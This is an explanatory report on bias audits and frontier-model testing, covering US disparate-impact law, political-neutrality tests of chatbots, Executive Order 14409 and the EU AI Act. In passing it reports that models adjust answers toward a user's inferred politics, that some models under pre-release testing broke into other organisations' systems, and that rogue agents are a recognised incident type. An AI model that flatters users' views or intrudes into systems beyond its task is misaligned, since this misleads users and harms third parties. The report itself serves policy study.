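An impact ratio compares outcomes between groups, but whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully depends on why the outcomes differ and what else the employer could have done. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, prohibits both intentional discrimination and some practices that harm a group, even without proof of intent. Lawyers call the second kind disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where an employer had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence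 test, although neither was significantly related to job performance.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a legal opinion from the Justice Department, sets out the three steps in such a case:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
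3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A bias audit mostly supplies evidence for the first step, and even there it may not isolate the cause. A ratio of 0.7 doesn't show whether the tool is related to the job or whether a better one exists. For the third step, a vendor could train several versions and compare them. Models built from the same data can differ in fairness, so the vendor may find a version with the same accuracy and a smaller disparity.

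Equal outcomes do not prove that a system is lawful. A tool that used a higher cut-off for women than for men could have an impact ratio of 1.0 and still treat individual women worse because of their sex. Cen and Alur acknowledge that queries alone can't establish a developer's intentions, so the auditor would also need design documents or messages between staff.

Correcting a disparity can be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case if it had used them. An agency that gave each racial group its own cut-off to equalise a fraud detector's false positive rates would face a similar objection. Removing an irrelevant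 input that causes wrong flags is easier to defend, particularly if the file shows that the change made the detector more accurate.

### US federal policy in 2026

The Trump administration has withdrawn much of the federal enforcement of disparate impact rules. In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, it told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program). In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programmes receiving federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

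The main change for employment is an opinion the Office of Legal Counsel issued on 9 June 2026. The office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to an employer's likely intent. It argued that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit will make decisions based on race to balance their numbers. The opinion would let an employer justify a practice merely by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose.

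The concern about incentives is reasonable, and the New Haven case is an example. A vendor might adjust scores by race to reach a required ratio of 0.8. But an audit can also lead a vendor to find and correct a mistake, as in the housing example, where the remedy was better instructions in Spanish. The opinion, however, treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose was to alter the racial balance. An agency that changes a model after a bias audit therefore has good reason to record which errors it was correcting.

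The opinion does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain possible. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, adds that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII and requested the opinion. The commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

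#### What changes for agencies

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations for federal agencies, effective 31 July 2026. Agencies must still use selection methods that are job-related, professionally developed and free of prohibited discrimination. An agency that buys a CV screener therefore still needs evidence that the scores relate to the work, but the regulations no longer refer to the guidelines' method for checking adverse impact.

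The legal position has changed less for federal agencies that use AI to make decisions about the public. Title VII covers employment, not benefits. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds federal agencies, has long required proof of a discriminatory purpose, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out, so a disparity alone did not violate it before 2025 either. Other laws may apply to a particular programme.

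M-25-21 still requires agencies to assess potential effects on civil rights before they use high-impact AI. A bias audit is also useful regardless of disparate impact law. If 60 of the 100 people a detector flags in one group are innocent, the agency is wasting its investigators' time and troubling those 60 people. An official can reject the system for that reason without deciding whether anyone has discriminated.

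The data for future audits may become scarcer. Since 1966, the EEOC has required larger employers to report their workers' race and sex on the EEO-1 form. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December 2026 to end the collection. The commission also plans to drop the record-keeping rules in the Uniform Guidelines. According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEO-1 and these rules together gave employers their legal basis for collecting such data from applicants and employees. Some states have their own reporting rules.

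New York City's audits also depend on data about applicants' race and sex. The city's rule takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1 form, and an employer that stops asking applicants for their race will have more people in the unknown category. A federal agency that buys a hiring tool may face the same problem, because the vendor's audit will depend on whatever demographic data its private customers still collect.

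## Bias and political neutrality tests of language models

A hiring tool makes the same kind of decision about every applicant, so an auditor can count how many people it selects from each group. A general chatbot makes no such decision when it explains a tax form or writes a speech about immigration. It usually has no record of a user's race or sex, and many requests have no correct answer from which to calculate an error rate. The invented housing chatbot was easier to audit because it told each user whether they were eligible.

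Testers write their own questions, in pairs, instead of comparing the answers that different groups of real users get, because those groups may also ask different questions.

### How a paired-prompt test works

A paired-prompt test changes one detail of a request, such as a name, a social group or a political side, and keeps the rest fixed. Testers send each version in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. A grader compares the two answers using a written rule, and the testers count how often the answers differ and who the difference favours.

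If only a name changes, the answers should usually have the same content. Anna and Fatima should get the same list of documents for a housing allowance application. A political pair is harder to grade because the answers are supposed to differ. Suppose testers send a chatbot these two requests:

- Write a persuasive paragraph in favour of rent control.
- Write a persuasive paragraph against rent control.

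In *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), a grader scores such pairs by answering A if the model helped the first side more, B if it helped the second side more, and C if it helped both equally or declined both equally.

Suppose the chatbot gives three reasons in each paragraph, but ends the one against rent control with an unrequested reminder that many tenants depend on it. The rule allows a grader who looks at effort and evidence to choose C, and one who objects to the reminder to choose A.

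An overall even-handedness score can also mislead. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 pairs of opposing political requests, and each treats both sides equally in 88 pairs. Both score 88%, but one favours the same side in all 12 remaining pairs, while the other favours each side in six. Only the first model consistently favours one side. The score may also count refusals as equal treatment. If a model declined both requests in 30 of its 88 even-handed pairs, it helped both sides equally in only 58, and a model that refused every political request would score 100%. The approval file therefore needs the number of pairs favouring each side and the number of joint refusals, as well as the percentage.

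### Graders, wording and the person asking

Amayuelas and colleagues applied their rule to 12,318 pairs from 11 models, covering 14 topics in 16 languages. Three language models from different developers graded the same pairs, and the share they rated even-handed ranged from about 86% to 97%. With a pass mark of 90%, the choice of grader could decide whether a product passed. All three graders found that the models treated the two sides less equally on gender, immigration and climate change than on other topics. But people checked only a sample of the cases where the graders disagreed, so a mistake shared by all three could partly explain this finding.

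The same researchers measured where a model's supposedly neutral text fell between its own texts for and against a position. About 88% of the variation was between texts by the same model, on the same topic and in the same language. They attribute this to the wording of the prompts, because it persisted when they turned off the models' randomness. Language accounted for 62% of the remaining, systematic variation, and the choice of model for only 12%. Some of the language effect may come from the translations, since they used only one set, but an agency should still test models in each language it serves.

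A newspaper's test in June 2026 shows how much the instructions matter. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported for the Washington Post that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. The system prompt limited every answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these conditions in stages:

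| Test conditions | Left-only answers, GPT-5.5 | Left-only answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's original test | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step changed the conditions and also kept only the questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, where rejecting the "right-leaning" answer is weak evidence of bias.

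Even on the remaining questions, the result depended on the scoring rule. GPT-5.5 included arguments from both sides in 81.1% of its answers, but under a stricter rule, 72.6% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left. Few people limit ChatGPT to 30 words, as the post points out, but an agency that answers the public by text message might. The Post's version would be the more realistic test for that agency. In any case, the agency should run the test with its own system prompt.

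A model's answers can also change with information about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions that Democrats and Republicans answer differently. Without any information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. This share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

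The models may already have been answering as if the user were on the left. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they were asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, and 75% of the time they chose the one Democrats prefer. A model's account of its own assumptions is weak evidence of how it produces answers, but the shift itself is large. A test in which nobody states a political view measures how the model treats one kind of user.

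### What M-26-04 asks of vendors

The Trump administration made political neutrality a condition of federal purchases in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. OMB explained how agencies should apply it in memorandum M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, which contains two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a language model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
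- **Ideological neutrality:** the model must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily find them.

A paired-prompt test can show that a model favours one side, but not that its developer intended it to. The exception for judgements prompted by the user is also unclear. A request for a conservative essay clearly qualifies, but a user who merely mentions being a Republican may not have asked for different answers.

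The memo covers any language model an agency buys, regardless of use. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

When an agency invites bids for a language model, it must request four items from the vendor:

1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
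2. a model, system or data card, which often includes test scores;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

A vendor can supply all four without a neutrality test, because OMB doesn't specify which scores a card must contain. An agency may ask for more if its planned use calls for it, and OMB suggests that models facing the public might. The further items include:

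- the results of the vendor's bias evaluations and the methods behind them, for which OMB gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example
- benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, in several languages where necessary
- the vendor's use of red-teaming to guard against biased output
- system prompts and the kinds of output that filters block
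- changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules
- changes a reseller made to the original developer's model

Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

OMB also wants contracts to identify the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. This makes it easier for an agency to terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A poor test result does not end the contract by itself, and OMB sets no score below which a model is in violation.

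### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy turned the memo into contract terms in an acquisition letter of 8 May 2026. The letter's clause requires that an AI system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. This is stricter than OMB's principle in one respect, because a contractor can break it without intending to. It is also easier to test, because the department needs evidence only of what the system does.

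The contractor must run and periodically update evaluations for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, including prompt pairs where feasible. It must check every year that the system still complies, and give advance written notice of material changes likely to affect neutrality. The department can ask for summaries of the results.

The clause is less clear about who writes the tests. Its phrase "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites" could mean that either the contractor or the department drafts them. A contractor free to choose the topics could leave out immigration and gender and get a better score.

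If the department reasonably finds a material failure, it can notify the contractor in writing and set a deadline for fixing the problem at the contractor's expense. If the contractor doesn't fix it in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or pursue termination. But the clause sets no numerical threshold for "systematically", so the parties would have to argue about how large a difference counts.

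The letter excludes management and operating contracts, which the department uses to run most of its national laboratories. The department says the policy is difficult to apply to research and promises further guidance.

### What developers and outside researchers measure

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The tasks range from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures: whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. The scores for even-handedness were:

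| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

With 1,350 pairs, chance could easily produce the one-point gap between the two Claude models, but not the five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The grader is a larger source of doubt. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the pairs, its grades differed from Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 8% of them, which is enough to reverse the five-point gap if most of the disagreements went the same way. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user asked. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise.

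Anthropic tested Grok, Llama and its own models with their system prompts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so the table is a poor guide to how the products would compare inside an agency's own system.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with slants from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, based on five kinds of bias: dismissal of the user's view, language that inflames it, political opinions presented as the tested model's own, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusals. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, particularly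 those with a liberal slant.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The estimate covers answers on every subject, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of answers were about politics, it would allow for bias in up to 1% of political answers.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people rate models' answers instead of using a grading model. They took 200 questions on 20 disputed American issues from Reddit posts and collected 1,600 answers from five models. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The researchers call an answer neutral if the opposing sides approve of it equally and no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's.

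People on the liberal side of an issue gave GPT-5.4's default answers an average approval rating of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people on the conservative side gave them 0.60. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.70 and 0.64. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side, the ratings were 0.69 and 0.68. People who disagree about abortion or gun control can therefore often approve of the same answer, although conservatives' approval fell considerably on abortion when the answer included the other side.

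#### Different ideas of neutrality

These tests overlap, but they do not measure the same thing. A refusal shows the difference:

| Test | What the grader judges | Effect of refusing to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two answers to requests from opposing sides | Counted on a separate measure |
| OpenAI | One answer, for five kinds of bias | Counts as bias if unjustified |
| Stray and colleagues | One answer, by people on both sides | Not neutral if another answer would please both sides more |

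One-sided essays also get different results depending on the test. An essay that a user requests passes Anthropic's test if the model would write an equally good one for the other side. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, answers written to argue the conservative side scored 0.74 among conservatives and 0.48 among liberals, which is far from neutral. OMB's exception for judgements that the user prompts is closer to Anthropic's approach.

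A model can also treat both sides equally and still give poor answers. Grok 4.1's default answers scored 0.61 with one side and 0.60 with the other, the smallest gap for any model's default answers in the survey. But on 19 of the 20 issues, another answer would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

None of these results shows that a model meets OMB's truth-seeking principle. A chatbot that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism could do well on even-handedness while misleading the public. Stray and colleagues avoid most such cases by choosing questions about values, such as support for carbon taxes, rather than facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) warn in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* that people may see a political slant in accurate information. An agency that tuned a model until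 nobody perceived a slant might make it less accurate.

### Whether the tests are good enough for procurement

An agency doesn't need a perfect definition of bias to find a serious fault, which is the case for using these tests in procurement. If a chatbot writes a full letter for one side and refuses to write one for the other, nearly any definition would count that as bias. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports on 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 Americans, who saw a slant towards Democrats in nearly all of 24 models. A simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant. An agency could also use the tests to correct bias, by adding such an instruction and rerunning the same test to see whether it worked.

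Others doubt that political bias is a single property that can be measured. Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. Schaul reports that many scholars consider neutrality impossible, because a middle position is also a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. This is a good argument against certifying a model as neutral in general, but a weaker one against a narrow contract term, such as a requirement to give equal help with public comments for and against a proposed rule. The agency would have chosen a definition that suits its use, and the vendor would know the test in advance.

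Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, is more concerned about who runs the tests. Hickok, whose organisation has also objected to the government's use of Grok, argues that vendors benefit from good scores and can tune their models to well-known benchmarks. According to Hickok, OMB's general rules on buying AI call for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 does not mention it. Under the memo, agencies also need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. An 18-month contract from September 2025, such as xAI's, could therefore run until early 2027 without the new terms.

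Anthropic partly answered this criticism by publishing its prompts and grading instructions, which let an agency repeat the test on the product it is buying. In case the published prompts have leaked into training data, the agency could write new, private prompt pairs on its own subjects and have people grade a sample of the responses. This would cost far less than designing a test from scratch, and the vendor would not control the questions or the grades.

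### Bias in everyday decisions

M-26-04 focuses mostly on politics, and New York's audit law covers only hiring and promotion. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for bias in ordinary activities such as shopping, childcare and dealing with public offices, taken from the American Time Use Survey, which sorts daily life into 17 areas. For each situation, GPT-5.4 played 20 characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups, and each character chose between two reasonable actions. The researchers measured the gap between the group that chose an action most often and the group that chose it least often.

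The researchers found 506 situations with a statistically significant gap. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character from the other political groups did. The researchers were searching for gaps and could rewrite a situation up to three times if they found none, so the total doesn't show how common bias is. With four attempts and a 5% false alarm rate, chance alone could produce a significant result up to 19% of the time. But when the researchers reran 306 of the situations on two other models, the groups' choices fell in a similar order in more than 90% of them, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the results.

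The researchers then showed pairs of these 306 cases to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed a review for bias. Cases with clearly high priority came from 16 of the 17 areas. The area of life explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority, so a list of regulated sectors would have been a poor guide to what these people wanted reviewed. They gave more weight to cases with high stakes and to cases in which every character from a group made the same choice.

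This is evidence that people see harms outside hiring and other regulated fields, but it doesn't show how much those harms worry them. Participants had to choose one case from each pair, even if neither worried them. They agreed on repeated pairs only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, although their combined choices produced a clearer ranking than random choices would have. Some dismissed a gap because it matched a stereotype they believed, such as women being more attentive to children. An agency that asked the public which biases to investigate might therefore overlook the most familiar ones.

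Small differences could matter when an agent acts for someone repeatedly. In an experiment with invented characters, 20 cases offered a choice between formal and informal channels. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. If an agent similarly assumed that a real claimant would prefer an informal channel, it might phone a benefits office instead of filing a form, and the claimant would have no written record to use in an appeal.

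## Tests of frontier models before release

The hypothetical housing agency tested its own chatbot but had no part in testing the underlying language model before its developer released it. Governments now take part in pre-release tests of some frontier models (the most capable models of their time). Their testers look mainly for abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer networks. An official who later approves one of these models for answering questions about rent may never see the test results.

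### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington and helped to turn the White House towards some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up this process:

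1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

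The director of the NSA makes the final decision on the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order is less clear about who decides whether an individual model is covered, because it lets a developer ask "the Federal Government" but doesn't name an official. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu understands the director to hold both powers, which would mean that one official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it.

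The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Thirty days is plenty of time to run a fixed benchmark several times, but it leaves little time for the developer to fix a serious problem and the testers to start again on the repaired version.

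Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, and it attaches no consequence to a high score. The developer of a covered model may release it on the thirty-first day, whatever the testers found. Strictly speaking, then, the tests do not inform an authorisation, because no official approves the release.

The difference may be smaller in practice. The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a preview window amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. China's filing procedure became a licence in effect, but an American company can still lawfully release a model without official acceptance. Whether the American process is voluntary in practice depends on how officials treat a company that declines to take part, and no such case is public.

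### The framework that nobody published

The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details with developers. They met the deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would learn the details.

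What outsiders know comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these points:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer does not publish its weights, and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two.
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
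- During the 30 days, only a limited number of government employees can use a model. It stays in a high-security environment that logs who had access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to hand over models that are as close as possible to release.

These accounts may be imprecise. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but by September were relying largely on memory of the framework.

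Test results are more useful when the model is nearly finished, because the tested configuration is closer to what customers will get. But the developer then has less time to fix a problem, and more money depends on the launch date.

Excluding open models leaves out the ones for which a test before release would matter most. A developer can withdraw a closed model or tighten its filters, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The exclusion is easier to understand for Chinese open models, since an American framework couldn't oblige their developers to cooperate, but that reason doesn't apply to an American company that plans to publish its weights.

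The second *Scoop* adds that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real incidents that advanced models cause before their release. By then, models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests before release can therefore cause harm themselves, and the public may hear of it only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

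#### The lawsuit and the autumn

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework's complete text under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House science office. It also wants to know which companies are taking part and what legal authority the framework rests on (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

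Protect Democracy asked the court for a preliminary injunction so that it would not have to wait for a full judgment. Its motion points to a debate in Congress over legal protections that were due to expire on 30 September. Gold Eagle, a government programme that coordinates AI-assisted cyber defence, depended on those protections. A win would probably not reveal the benchmark, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records, but it could reveal the definitions, the list of companies and the rules for handling a model.

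CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The administration's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general.) The accord is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An audit of a company's controls can show that it follows its own procedures, but it wouldn't tell an official what a given model can do.

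### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Before the order, the main federal tester of frontier models was CAISI, the part of NIST that ran the agent-hijacking tests. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements. It also has a memorandum with GSA to support evaluations for federal procurement, so it is one of the few bodies that could use findings from pre-release tests to inform purchasing decisions.

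The executive order gives the centre no role of its own. Agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are responsible for the benchmark. A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented it, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

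Members of both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House in June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. In August the Democratic representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre had removed documentation of its testing agreements with companies. He also asked about reports that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

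The centre has continued to publish since the June instruction. NIST's list of its publications includes assessments from after that date of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and one of a third, Kimi K3, carried out with the UK AI Security Institute. In October the centre, CISA and the NSA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). In November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide. These publications include no results on unreleased American models. The one report on the list that describes a test before deployment dates from the centre's time as the AI Safety Institute, so outsiders had little of this kind to read even before June.

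#### Who the testers answer to

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that politics could influence the centre's decisions, or that its findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

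The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would benefit from more money and more stable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted four days in April, the next resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described a draft bill that would have authorised $100 million, but the bill had not been introduced and had little prospect of passing in that Congress.

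There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The account of the reporting arrangement comes from two anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Still, the worry is harder to dismiss than it would have been a year earlier. If the centre published its methods and results, a company or university could rerun a test and notice that a conclusion didn't fit the numbers. When the results stay inside the government, outsiders have to trust everyone who handles them, which now reportedly includes a political office. Agencies usually ask that a reviewer be independent of the developer, but that does not protect findings from political interference.

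### How much needs to be secret

The government has good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Budd asks for more publication but accepts that adversaries may steal the technology and that the NSA's expertise is critical in dealing with the security risks. Criminals could use a detailed report on a model's hacking skills to choose which model to try and for what. A published benchmark would also soon leak into training data, as public tests tend to do. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

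All of these are reasons to protect test questions, detailed results and the model itself, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the rules of the procedure. A hacker learns nothing useful from knowing who decides, how long the review takes, what counts as an open model, or how a company can contest a finding. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework, so keeping the whole text private was the White House's choice.

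That choice disadvantages companies as well as the public. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that a small developer has to decide whether to join without having read the terms. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Protect Democracy goes further and accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before and of playing them off against each other. Even if those accusations are wrong, a fair official would have trouble proving that the process was fair.

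Liu's proposals for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the benchmark classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are nonprofit laboratories that work almost entirely for a government sponsor. Liu suggests four that already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies with clearance would still make the final decision.

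Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water utility could then check whether it qualifies for early access to a model, and a utility that was rejected could point to the criterion it thinks it meets.

The first proposal would catch technical mistakes, such as a faulty grader or a task that no model could solve. These checks would be useful in a young field. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". However, although the laboratories are independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, they are not independent of the Pentagon, because they get most of their money from the departments whose benchmark they would be checking. Their reports would presumably be classified too. An extra assessor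 would also use up some of the 30 days, a delay that Liu considers manageable. The second proposal would cost little and is hard to object to, because publishing criteria reveals nothing about a model.

### The European Union's duties on providers

The European Union's AI Act instead requires the developer to test the model and lets the government check. This requirement applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will.

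Article 55 of the Act requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

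These powers arrived in stages:

- Since 2 August 2025, the duties have applied to providers of new models.
- Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.
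- By 2 August 2027, models that were already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above a classified threshold | Models with systemic risk, presumed above a published training threshold |
| Who tests | Government, if the developer agrees | Developer, with possible evaluation by the Commission |
| Timing of government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Mostly after release |
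| Risks tested | Advanced cyber capabilities | Systemic risks generally |
| If a developer refuses | No penalty in the order | Fine or restriction of market access |

The European rules don't require approval before release either. A provider may put a model on the market without waiting for an official to read its test report, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before that point. American testers can therefore see a model earlier, but only if the provider agrees, while European officials have the power to require access but will usually get it later. An official in The Hague who wants to buy the model doesn't automatically get the provider's full documentation, which the provider must give to the Commission's AI Office on request.

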